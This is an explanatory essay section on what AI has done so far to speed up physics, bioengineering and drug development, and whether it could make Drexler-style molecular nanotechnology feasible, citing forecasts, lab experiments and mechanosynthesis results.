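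Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains that the theorem rules out a kind of quantum speed-up that most experts already doubted. It does not affect Shor's algorithm or the use of quantum computers to simulate chemistry and physics, which many people expect to be their most useful application. Aaronson also thinks people would very likely have proved the conjecture given some more years, so AI may have saved only those years here.

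The fluid and quantum results are both deductions from equations or rules that physicists already use. Finding out which equations describe the world also requires observation.

### Prediction: hurricanes

Weather forecasting is a part of physics with plentiful observations. Conventional models divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve the equations of fluid flow step by step. AI models learn from decades of past weather how the atmosphere tends to change from one state to the next. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that its model can give an extra day of warning, because its three-day forecasts are on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Weather forecasts have historically gained about one day of useful range per decade, so this is roughly a decade of improvement.

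The model has also done well on storms that formed after its developers built it. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, compared forecasts from the 2026 season up to early September. DeepMind's model predicted the paths of storms in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific more accurately than any other public model. It also beat the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% five days ahead.

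These forecasts still depend on conventional physics-based models. *WeatherNext 3*, which describes DeepMind's newer global model, explains that the leading AI weather models learned only from "analysis" data. These data are reconstructions of past weather that combine measurements with a conventional model, and AI forecasts inherit any bias in them. The newer model also uses satellite images and weather station readings, which makes it less dependent on analysis data.

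Like AlphaFold, the hurricane model learned from a large store of data, and forecasters find out within days whether a prediction was right. Many physicists have neither advantage. For instance, nobody has a comparable record of plasma in a working fusion power plant, because no such plant exists.

### Designing experiments

Computers have also designed experiments that physicists had not thought of. *AI Is Inventing Physics Experiments Humans Never Even Imagined* (Leong, 2026) describes how the physicist Mario Krenn, whose team was stuck on a problem in quantum optics, left a program running overnight to search for an arrangement of equipment. By the next day it had found one that worked but looked odd to the team. Krenn and four colleagues described the program, Melvin, in *Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (2016). Melvin combines virtual mirrors, beam splitters and other parts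 at random, calculates what the arrangement would do to light, and compares the result with the goal. When an arrangement succeeds, Melvin removes unnecessary parts and keeps the rest as a building block for later searches.

Physicists in Vienna have built at least one experiment based on a Melvin design. In 2018 they used it to link three particles of light in a more complex quantum state than anyone had previously made with three particles. Building it took much longer than one night, partly because they first had to develop a brighter light source.

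Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari applied a related method to gravitational-wave detectors in *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2025). These detectors use lasers to measure tiny stretches in space caused by events such as black hole collisions. The program starts with a large grid of possible lasers, mirrors and other parts, each with adjustable settings. It can add or remove parts by gradually changing these settings, because a mirror that reflects no light has the same effect as no mirror. It makes small changes that improve the simulated detector, and repeats the search from many random starting points. The best designs it found could survey up to 50 times as much of the universe as the best human designs, depending on the type of event.

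If collisions are spread evenly through space, a detector that surveys 50 times the volume records about as many in a week as the older design records in a year. That could matter more than building the detector sooner. But the gain exists only in simulation, and every large gravitational-wave observatory now operating follows a human design. The simulation also has to include every important source of noise, and physicists often discover new sources only after they switch a detector on.

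### How much could AI shorten a large project?

AI may soon produce new theories far faster than physicists can test them. When two theories agree with all existing measurements, more calculation can show where their predictions differ, but someone still has to measure the difference. That may require a particle accelerator, telescope or detector that does not exist yet.

The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) is a good example because its history is well documented. It has two detectors, in Washington State and Louisiana, each with two four-kilometre arms. The US National Science Board approved construction in 1990, and LIGO first detected a gravitational wave in September 2015. The last column of the table illustrates what good AI might have achieved with the same builders and suppliers.

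| Stage | Actual time | What AI could have shortened | Illustrative time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed design, choice of sites and funding (1990–1994) | 4 years | Most of the design work, but little of the politics | 1 year |
| Building the observatories and installing the first instruments (1994–2002) | 8 years | Planning, ordering and the diagnosis of faults | 6 years |
| Tuning the detectors and observing (2002–2010) | 8 years | Much of the tuning and data analysis | 4 years |
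| Installing and tuning more sensitive instruments (2010–2015) | 5 years | Some of the planning and tuning | 4 years |
| Total | 25 years | | 15 years |

If these guesses are right, the project would have run about 1.7 times faster. Building and installation take up most of the remaining time, so they limit the speedup, as Amdahl's formula describes. A better plan might have saved more. The first instruments detected no gravitational waves in eight years, so if AI had enabled the team to build the sensitive version from the start, the first detection might have come after about ten years. However, the team learned from the first instruments how to make the later ones work, and an AI without that experience might have designed something that failed.

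AI can help tune scientific instruments. In 2025 Google DeepMind and LIGO scientists reported that an AI-trained controller had cut the noise from one of LIGO's most troublesome mirror controls by a factor of at least 30. They could test it quickly because the detector already existed.

AI could also make discoveries in existing data, without waiting for a new machine. LIGO publishes its recordings, and a group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton found several black-hole collisions in them that LIGO's own searches had missed. Telescopes and particle accelerators have produced far more data than physicists have had time to analyze fully. AI could search all of it for effects nobody thought to look for. But it could find only what the instruments were sensitive enough to record, and a surprising result would often need a new measurement to confirm it.

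Much of applied physics does not need giant instruments. Researchers who work on lasers, batteries or computer chips can often run an experiment in days with equipment that fits in one room, and AI can already operate some of that equipment, including certain microscopes. Better simulation could also replace some physical tests. Justin Beroz, the turbulence specialist whom Kovac interviewed, says that a new aircraft can take a decade and $30 billion to develop. He says roughly half of that time and money goes on building and testing physical models, because airflow simulation software is so poor. By his estimate, development would still take about five years if AI did all the other work instantly, but an AI that made the simulations reliable could shorten that time too.

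Applied physics probably matters more for catastrophic risk than the search for new fundamental laws. A dangerous device might need only known physics, and even a fundamental discovery can be cheap. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in 1938 with equipment that fitted on a table. Most of the money for the first atomic bombs went to factories for producing enriched uranium and plutonium.

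## What has AI done for bioengineering, and what still limits it?

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that powerful AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He called this the "compressed 21st century". Most of what biologists know came from slow experiments on cells, animals and people, so the forecast depends on AI doing more than analysing data. Amodei imagines a "virtual biologist" that invents new methods and directs robots or human assistants, as the head of a laboratory directs graduate students.

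### The case for a compressed century

Amodei's 5 to 10 years begin only when powerful AI exists. He defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for weeks, and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. His definition is much more demanding than DeepMind's definition of AGI.

Amodei uses the economic idea of marginal returns, the gain from adding a little more of one input, to ask how much and how soon greater intelligence would help with a given task. In biology, he expects intelligence to have high returns in discovering general tools for measuring or changing living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He guesses that biologists make about one such discovery a year and that these discoveries drive more than half of progress in the field.

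He thinks a large supply of talented researchers could make these discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many of the projects cost little, and many of the discoveries could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but 25 years passed before anyone turned it into a gene-editing tool.

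The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. For most of those years, nobody knew what the odd DNA repeats were for. Researchers worked it out in 2005, once public databases held enough virus DNA to show that it matched the stretches between the repeats. An experiment confirmed the idea in 2007. Smarter biologists might have saved several years, but they would still have needed the virus sequences.

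Amodei accepts that some delays are unavoidable, because experiments take time and some have to follow others. He is therefore very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, though he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years if enough projects run in parallel. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* gives no reason why AI would stay only slightly smarter than the best humans for a decade. Amodei anticipates this objection in a footnote. He expects that AI will probably build better AI, but that the extra intelligence will add less and less. He is probably right that it will add less if experiments are the main bottleneck.

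The forecast's dates have not slipped. In 2024 Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, which would have put the results between 2031 and 2036. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he predicted AI could help cure most diseases within 5 to 10 years, which gives the same range. He has since made a similar forecast in a video for investors before Anthropic's stock-market listing, where he had an obvious interest in optimism. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out that the original timeline was conditional on powerful AI. Amodei said in January that AI as capable as all humans could still be up to two years away (Fortune, 2026). The 5 to 10 years may therefore not have begun, so slow progress in medicine so far is little evidence against him.

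### Why AI could predict protein structures

AlphaFold is the best precedent for his view. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and that shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment could take months or years. In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold predicted most shapes about as accurately as experiments measure them. Two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

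Predicting protein structures suited AI unusually well because the task had a clear target, shared data and a fair test. The input is a sequence of letters, and the output is a set of positions for the atoms. Laboratories had been depositing structures in a public archive since 1971, and by 2020 it held about 170,000. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of the CASP competition had given teams the sequences of proteins with unpublished structures. They scored each prediction from 0 to 100, with about 90 counting as comparable to an experiment. On the hardest proteins, the best teams scored about 40 in 2016. AlphaFold scored 87 in that category in 2020 and 92 overall.

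Few medical questions have all of these advantages. Whether a new drug will damage the liver, for example, depends on the dose, the patient and the other medicines the patient takes. Companies keep much of their data on failed drugs private, and the only decisive test is to give the drug to people. Ageing is even harder to study, because scientists disagree about what to measure and a full test in humans would take decades.

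Large amounts of data do not always help. Biologists have switched genes on or off in millions of cells and recorded how other genes respond. In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders found that several large AI models trained on cell data predicted these responses no better than very simple formulas did. Newer models may do better. But Amodei himself says that the quality of biological data is a bigger problem than the quantity, because few measurements isolate one effect from the thousands of other things happening in a cell.

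### Designing new proteins

Protein design reverses the AlphaFold problem by starting with a shape or function and looking for a sequence that will produce it. AI is now good at designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, as many medicines must. Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo, which Amodei cites alongside AlphaFold, produced binders for seven of the eight targets DeepMind reported on in 2024. For those seven, between 9% and 88% of the designs worked, depending on the target. With older methods, laboratories often had to screen thousands of candidates to find one binder.

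Enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions, are harder to design than binders. A binder needs to hold one shape against its target, but an enzyme must bind a molecule, guide it through several short-lived intermediate forms and then release it. Moving an atom by a fraction of its own width can stop the reaction. In 2025 David Baker's group at the University of Washington reported enzymes designed from scratch that carried out a multi-step reaction, although many natural enzymes are still much faster. A medicine must also survive in the body, reach the right tissue and avoid provoking the immune system, and design programs can only partly predict whether it will.

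Each design also has to be made before anyone can test it. Laboratories usually put the DNA for a protein into living cells and wait for them to grow. In cell-free protein synthesis, technicians instead break cells open, collect the machinery inside, and mix it with DNA, amino acids, salts and a source of energy. This method is quick because it avoids the wait for cells to grow, but it is expensive, and the ingredients affect one another in ways that are hard to predict.

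### Experiments that AI directed

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used AI to look for a cheaper mixture for making proteins. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes how GPT-5 designed batches of reactions, Ginkgo's robots ran them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. A typical plate held 78 mixtures with four copies of each. Over six rounds in six months, the lowest cost of making a fluorescent test protein fell to $422 per gram, compared with $698 in the lowest earlier report. The yield also rose by 27%.

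It is unclear how much of the 40% saving came from GPT-5. Cell extract and DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of the earlier recipe. The standard protocol, which Ginkgo's staff wrote, used about a sixth less extract and two fifths less DNA per reaction than that recipe, so GPT-5 did not choose those reductions, though it did find mixtures that gave a high yield despite them. The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, after staff had redesigned the DNA and improved the extract. At the same point, GPT-5 gained access to the internet and to the paper describing the earlier record. Smith and colleagues did not test a human team or a simpler search program on the same robots, so nobody knows how well either would have done.

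The result may not transfer easily to other proteins. When Smith and colleagues used one of the best mixtures to make twelve other proteins, a standard laboratory test clearly showed only six, and a more sensitive test detected nine. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports this limit and says the work still needed experienced people to handle ingredients and improve procedures.

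*Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that looked for new facts about baker's yeast. A logic program searched for patterns in a database of about 60,000 known relations between yeast genes, chemicals and traits. It produced 1,933 hypotheses, mostly of the form "more of this amino acid will make yeast more or less resistant to that poison". GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, planned the experiments. A robot grew the yeast for 20 hours, and other machines measured its growth and chemistry.

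Brunnsåker and colleagues report on nine hypotheses, one of which they checked against existing data. For three of the nine, growth changed in the predicted direction and a control substance did not have the same effect. In one of these successes, caffeine alone cut growth by 53%, and adding the amino acid arginine cut it considerably more than the two substances' separate effects would suggest. Most of the other predictions failed, and some experiments showed the opposite of what the system had predicted.

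The system had wrongly predicted that glutamate would make yeast more vulnerable to formic acid, but the failed experiment proved useful. A statistical program searched the chemical measurements for substances linked to survival and picked out aminoadipate. In a new experiment, aminoadipate partly protected the yeast, an effect nobody had shown before. People still prepared solutions, moved some plates and checked each plan for safety. In Wik (2026), *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, two of the researchers say that such systems will for now add to the work of human scientists without replacing them. The discoveries are small, but the system's language model was already two years old when the paper came out.

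Other systems propose ideas, and people run the experiments. Google's Co-Scientist, which Gottweis, Weng and colleagues describe in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, uses several agents to generate and compare hypotheses. PsyPost's *Google’s AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* describes early evidence published in two journals. In one of the studies, a Stanford group led by Gary Peltz asked the system for ways to treat liver scarring. It suggested three types of drug that affect how cells switch genes on and off. The group tested them on small pieces of liver tissue grown from human cells, and two of the types reduced the scarring. Drugs aimed at two targets that Peltz had picked did not. The result is encouraging, but the comparison was very small, and results in lab-grown tissue may not hold in patients.

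According to a commentator cited in Clinical Laboratory International, the confirmed ideas from Co-Scientist and a similar system, Robin, mostly recombine facts already in the literature. Such recombination can still be valuable because no biologist can read everything, and Amodei's argument relies partly on there being many such connections to find.

Anthropic announced a less familiar discovery in September 2026. Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System*, reports that about 950 Claude agents analysed more than 200,000 DNA sequences and found an unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Researchers then confirmed the finding in the laboratory. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), its scientists gave only high-level direction. But the company does not know what the system does, as Bassi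 (2026) explains in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*. Hunt (2026) reported that the announcement has caused some controversy. The closest parallel is the discovery of the CRISPR repeats, which biologists noticed long before anyone could use them. Amodei's forecast depends on how much of such a delay AI can remove.

### What makes biology slow

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biology with mathematics, where checking is so easy that an AI can try huge numbers of candidates and build on the best. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and settles only part of the question. An AI has to learn from feedback that is infrequent, late and full of errors.

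Many experiments can go only as fast as cells or animals grow. If a test takes a second, an AI can make 86,400 attempts in a day, each informed by the one before. However many robots it has, it can make at most 438 such attempts in a year with a 20-hour yeast culture, and only four with a three-month animal study. But this waiting is not always the main delay. Most of the OpenAI and Ginkgo reactions ran for about 20 hours, so six rounds needed only about five days of waiting if all the plates in a round ran together. The project took six months because people and machines had a lot of other work to do.

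Noise makes the problem worse. In the first round at Ginkgo, identical reactions on the same plate could differ by more than 40%. With four copies of each mixture, the average would still be uncertain by about 20%, so a mixture that was 20% better could easily look worse. GPT-5 flagged the variation in its notes. Staff changed several of the stock solutions, and the typical variation fell to 17%. Because uncertainty shrinks only with the square root of the number of copies, this change reduced it as much as running more than five times as many copies would have.

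Biologists also lack reliable models of a whole organism. Mice are poor guides to many human diseases, cell cultures are usually worse, and nobody can simulate a human body well enough to predict a new drug's effects. Amodei hopes that AI will develop better substitutes, including simulations, that reduce the need for human trials. But researchers can trust a substitute only after comparing its predictions with results in real patients. Records of past trials would help with drugs that resemble existing ones. The first reliable comparison for a new kind of treatment would have to come from new trials.

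### One drug from target to approval

A new drug takes 10 to 15 years on average and costs $1 billion to $2.5 billion, and over 90% of attempts fail, according to MIT Technology Review's *Closing the data loop in AI-driven drug discovery* (2026). AI has saved time in developing rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico used AI both to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. Shimabukuro (2026) calls rentosertib the most important clinical milestone so far for AI-designed drugs.

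The typical times below come from a widely used 2010 model by Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly.

| Stage | Typical time | What AI has shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and improving a molecule | 4.5 years | A great deal: about 1.5 years for rentosertib, including the choice of target |
| Safety tests in cells and animals | 1 year | Little so far |
| Phase 1: safety in a small group of people | 1.5 years | Little so far |
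| Phase 2: first evidence that the drug works | 2.5 years | Some planning and analysis |
| Phase 3: large trials | 2.5 years | Some planning and analysis |
| Application and review by regulators | 1.5 years | Some paperwork |
| Total | 13.5 years | About 10.5 years at rentosertib's early pace |

At that pace, a drug would reach patients about 1.3 times as fast. If AI cut the time before the first human trial to zero, eight years would remain, and the drug would reach patients 1.7 times as fast.

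Rentosertib has passed an early phase 2 trial with 71 patients in China. Insilico and its partners published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air on average than at the start, while those on a placebo had lost about 20. The trial was mainly designed to test safety, and only 18 patients took the highest dose, so larger and longer trials are needed to show whether the benefit is real and lasts.

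AI might do more for medicine by choosing drugs that work than by designing them quickly. In the Eli Lilly model, only about 12% of drugs that enter phase 1 win approval, and phase 2 has the lowest success rate, at 34%. Many drugs fail there because blocking the target does not help patients. If AI picked targets well enough to double the phase 2 success rate, half as many candidates would need to enter phase 1 for each approved drug. Each drug would still take as long to develop, but about twice as many could be approved with the same hospitals and budgets.

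More effective drugs could also be tested in smaller trials. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect a benefit. The number required falls with the square of the effect, so a drug with three times the benefit needs roughly a ninth as many patients. He cites the COVID-19 vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months, and thinks a year from start to finish is realistic for a drug that works very well.

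The vaccine trials also benefited from how common infections were in 2020, which let researchers count enough cases within months. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease would take longer, because even if the drug worked perfectly, researchers would have to wait for untreated patients to fall ill. They could use blood tests that track the disease instead of waiting for symptoms, but only if they had already shown that changing the test result changes the disease. Amodei's forecast therefore looks most plausible for illnesses in which a good treatment works quickly and visibly, and least plausible for slow diseases and ageing.

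### Misuse

Clinical trials would not slow someone who wanted to use biology to cause harm, but the practical difficulty of laboratory work might.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI reduces that difficulty. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to work alone on tasks that build skills with both peaceful and harmful uses. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The others could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

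The trial could have missed a real effect because so few people finished. The AI group got further through almost every stage of the work, and when Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was from slightly less likely to 2.6 times as likely. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because handling delicate materials is easier to learn by watching.

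Developers have since become more cautious. In 2025 OpenAI began applying stricter biological safeguards to its most capable systems as a precaution, without definite evidence that they could help a novice do serious harm. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower risk threshold, which concerns help with known chemical or biological weapons. Two months later it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 remained below the higher threshold, which concerns help with new ones. The novices in the trial used models more than a year older than these, so their results don't measure how much today's models would help a beginner.

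## Could AI make molecular nanotechnology possible soon?

Drexler's molecular nanotechnology would build things with stiff parts that grip each molecule and carry it to a chosen place, much as robots assemble cars. Living cells instead use enzymes and other soft proteins that drift in water. *Nanotechnology Critique* (1990) described Drexler's vision as microscopic robots that copy themselves and run on tiny mechanical computers. He worked out the physics in *Nanosystems*, a graduate-level book that grew out of his MIT doctoral thesis, according to EA Forum's *Eric Drexler*. He calls this kind of work exploratory engineering, which uses known physics to find out whether a technology that nobody can build yet is feasible.

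Yudkowsky's lower bound on what a superintelligence could do depends on this physics. The best evidence about how much laboratory work molecular nanotechnology would require comes from people who have tried to develop it.

### How the factory would work

Chemists usually mix reactive substances in a liquid or gas and let the molecules collide at random. In mechanosynthesis, a machine presses two reactive molecules together at a chosen spot. The tool can't grip single atoms by friction, so it has to form a chemical bond with its cargo. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2023) compares this to a bricklayer who must glue a hand to every brick, glue the brick to the wall and then pull the hand free.

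The proposal has four stages:

1. A reactive tool tip picks up a few atoms, such as a pair of carbon atoms, and presses them against a surface until they bond to it. The tip then pulls away. If its own bond with the atoms breaks first, they stay on the surface.
2. A computer repeats the operation at a planned series of positions and builds up a solid object.
3. Many tips work in parallel. A single tip that placed one carbon pair every second would need about 2,800 years to build a cubic micrometre of diamond, roughly the volume of a bacterium. A million tips could do it in a day.
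4. The factory makes all the parts of a second factory, and then both make more. After 30 doublings there would be about a billion of them.

The tips and arms have to be stiff, so Drexler's followers focused on diamond and "diamondoid" materials. Chemists use "diamondoid" for small, cage-shaped molecules of carbon and hydrogen, but nanotechnology writers often use it for any material of similar stiffness to diamond.

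### Sticking and shaking

The best-known objection came from the chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering carbon-60, a ball-shaped molecule. In 2001 he argued that a molecular machine would have "sticky fingers", because atoms would cling to whatever tool moved them. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, moves carbon-60 molecules around on silicon. He said in a 2004 debate that he had lost count of the experiments in which a molecule stuck permanently to the tip of his microscope.

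Heat is another difficulty. Molecules at room temperature never stop jiggling, and a tool that jiggles too much will put its cargo in the wrong place. The typical size of the movement in one direction is:

σ = √(k_B T / k)

Here T is the absolute temperature, k is the stiffness of the tool's support, and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature to energy. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, the tool wobbles by about 0.02 nanometres at room temperature, roughly an eighth of the distance between neighbouring atoms in diamond. If the support is a hundred times softer, the wobble is 0.2 nanometres, which is more than the distance between those atoms. This is why Drexler wanted stiff materials. Cooling also helps. At 4 K (four degrees above absolute zero), the wobble is nearly nine times smaller than at room temperature.

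In *Soft Machines* (2004), the physicist Richard Jones recommended working with the jiggling instead. A commenter on the online essay *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* summarises the book as arguing that random motion and self-assembly are the sensible approach at this scale. Cells already work this way. Molecules wander until they meet the right partner, and proteins fold themselves into shape. The drawback is a loss of control. Muireall, who commented on titotal's essay, points out that without stiff parts each step succeeds only some of the time, so the system also needs ways to repair and recycle its products. That could make it just as hard to design.

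Researchers have made good progress with soft materials. They can design strands of DNA that fold themselves into cubes, spheres and tiny flasks, and one team has used a DNA device against tumours in mice. Another team built a molecular arm that picks up a smaller molecule, swings it across and lets it go when the acidity of the surrounding liquid changes. None of these devices is close to being a general-purpose factory.

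### The attempt to build with diamond

In the early 2000s Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two theorists who had taken up Drexler's ideas, started the Nanofactory Collaboration. They planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, assemble complex structures, learn to run many tips at once and finally build a factory that could copy itself. They expected to finish the first three steps by 2023. The project never got as much money as they wanted, and as far as titotal could tell, every publication it listed was theory or simulation.

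One simulation tested a tip that held a pair of carbon atoms between two germanium atoms at the corner of a diamondoid cage. The tip was stable on its own, but two tips that met could fuse, and a tip could ruin itself by tearing hydrogen atoms off its neighbour. Pressing the carbon pair onto diamond released energy, so the pair would bond easily. Pulling the tip away without the carbon was harder, because it took less energy to rip the carbon back off the surface than to leave it there. In five simulated trials, the germanium tip left the carbon behind only once, and a silicon version never did. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tip succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

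Moriarty led the Collaboration's only experimental team. In the 2004 debate he had called even the basic reaction "practically near-impossible", but his correspondence with Freitas persuaded him to try it. Before his team could place atoms on diamond, it had to image the atoms already there using an atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with a very fine tip. After ten months the team had a few blurry images and gave up on diamond.

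Much of the trouble came from maintaining the tip. When working on silicon, researchers can usually restore a blunt tip by pushing it into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team repeatedly had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. Years of calculations about the best tip for placing carbon had not prepared anyone for this problem.

Experiments on silicon went better. *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* (Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues, 2026) reviews two decades of work by Moriarty's group, including an experiment in which the tip flipped a tilted pair of silicon atoms from one position to the other. But over hundreds of attempts on the undisturbed surface, the group never flipped one pair without disturbing a neighbour.

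By 2023 titotal judged the field "fairly dead", but not discredited, because most good research ideas fail. At the rate research was then going, titotal guessed that a factory like Drexler's was at least 60 years away, if it was possible at all. Moriarty, whom titotal consulted, said that nobody had yet used a scanning microscope to assemble even a crude three-dimensional structure.

### Carbon pairs on silicon

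Freitas and Merkle continued their work and are both co-authors of three recent papers from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company with funding from the Canadian Bank Note Company and the Canadian government.

An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp metal tip over a surface and measures a tiny electric current between the two. Nobody can be sure how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged, so its chemistry is unpredictable. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's method, which avoids using such a tip. The moving part is instead a silicon chip with a flat end, which serves as the building site, and tall molecules are scattered over the surface below. When the chip passes over one of these molecules, the molecule acts as the sharp tip and produces an image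 of the building site, and it can also react with the site.

Each molecule has a diamondoid cage for a body and three legs that attach to the surface. At the top, a germanium atom holds a pair of carbon atoms, and an iodine atom caps the pair until the team needs it. In their first demonstration, Barrera and colleagues used these molecules to remove single hydrogen atoms from the chip and succeeded in 27 of 28 attempts.

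In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) went on to place carbon. They worked at 4 K on silicon with a protective layer of hydrogen. They first used voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms, leaving two reactive spots. Then they knocked the iodine cap off a molecule, lined its carbon pair up with the spots and turned off the voltage, so that only mechanical force would drive the reaction. They repeatedly brought the surfaces together and separated them, going 50 picometres (less than half the length of the carbon pair) closer each time and taking an image after each approach. When the image suddenly changed, they knew the molecule had lost its carbon. The pair had bonded to the silicon, and its bond with the germanium had broken as the surfaces separated.

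By moving to a fresh molecule each time, they placed nine pairs in the shape of an X. They also added new pairs to existing ones to make chains of four carbon atoms. One sequence put two of these chains side by side:

| Step | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place one carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to a four-atom chain | 45 of 49 | 92% |
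| Extend the other pair to match | 27 of 32 | 84% |

Multiplying these rates gives about a 70% chance of completing the eight-atom pattern without a mistake. The microscope does not identify elements directly, so Cowie and colleagues worked out what they had made by comparing its images with simulations and ruling out alternatives. Their evidence is strong for the single pairs and a little weaker for the chains, where the simulated image has a detail that the real one lacks.

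The results partly answer Smalley. In a companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried the same molecule on bare silicon, where it left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. Often it pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then made a similar molecule in which a carbon atom replaces the germanium and grips the carbon pair more tightly. It removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at the milder temperature of 77 K, and the team used it to carve an L-shaped pit about ten atoms in size. So although the fingers are sticky, chemists can choose what they stick to by changing the molecule.

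This is roughly the first step of the old Nanofactory plan, on an easier material than diamond. The carbon structures are only one layer deep, and none of them is a working part. Each molecule delivers a single pair before the operators move on to another, whereas a factory would need reloadable tools.

AI seems to have contributed almost nothing to the progress since 2023. Blue and colleagues say they asked Microsoft Copilot to imitate peer reviewers' comments on their drafts, and they mention no other use. The main texts of the other two papers mention no use of AI. That progress therefore shows what a well-funded human team can do, and it came sooner than titotal's essay suggested.

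### How few errors would a factory need?

A success rate of 93% is impressive for a single chemical reaction between two chosen molecules, but it is far too low for manufacturing. If every step has to work and nobody can repair a mistake, the chance of finishing a structure is:

P = pⁿ

where p is the chance that one step succeeds and n is the number of steps. The chance falls quickly as structures grow:

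| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 48% | 0.07% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The failure rate would have to be about 7 in 10 million per step for an even chance of completing a million steps. A million steps, each adding a pair of carbon atoms, would build a diamond cube only about 22 nanometres wide.

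If the operators could detect and undo every failure, a 100-step structure would take only about 108 attempts at a 93% success rate, or an average of about 1.08 per step. With repair, success depends on how often something goes wrong that nobody can fix. Cells, for example, keep errors to roughly one per billion letters of copied DNA only because they proofread the copy and correct most of the mistakes.

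Early results suggest that repair is possible on silicon. Blue and colleagues sometimes dislodged an extra silicon atom by accident, but they could remove it with another molecule. Alonso Perez and colleagues describe how two other groups used a microscope tip to put hydrogen atoms back on silicon, which the Nottingham group had tried and failed to do. Replacing hydrogen could be useful because 9 of the 24 failures in Cowie and colleagues' sequence were accidental removals of a hydrogen atom. A misplaced carbon atom may be harder to remove, especially once later layers have covered it.

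Proving that a process is reliable enough would also take a long time. Even the perfect record of 163 removals is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 2%. To be reasonably confident that the rate was below 7 in 10 million, a team would need more than four million successes in a row. A single instrument making one attempt a minute would take about eight years to do that.

### AI at the microscope

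No human operator could do this by hand, so any serious attempt would need automation, some of which already exists. Alonso Perez and colleagues note that ordinary software was arranging atoms into planned patterns more than a decade ago, and that one team used it to build a memory device in many thousands of automated steps. More recently, programs that learn by trial and error have pulled molecules out of a layer one at a time and moved single silver atoms to chosen positions.

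In most of this work, researchers slide atoms across a surface. Lifting atoms and putting them down is harder, because contact can change the tip. When the Nottingham group deposited copper atoms from a tip, it could sometimes place several single atoms one after another, but usually a clump soon came off instead. The group also built a compact triangle of three copper atoms, which it could not make by pushing atoms sideways. Alonso Perez and colleagues ask whether AI that controlled the tip and corrected errors could lead to something like Drexler's factory. They think this would require much more than better ways of moving atoms, because the system would also have to recognise what it was looking at and decide what to do next.

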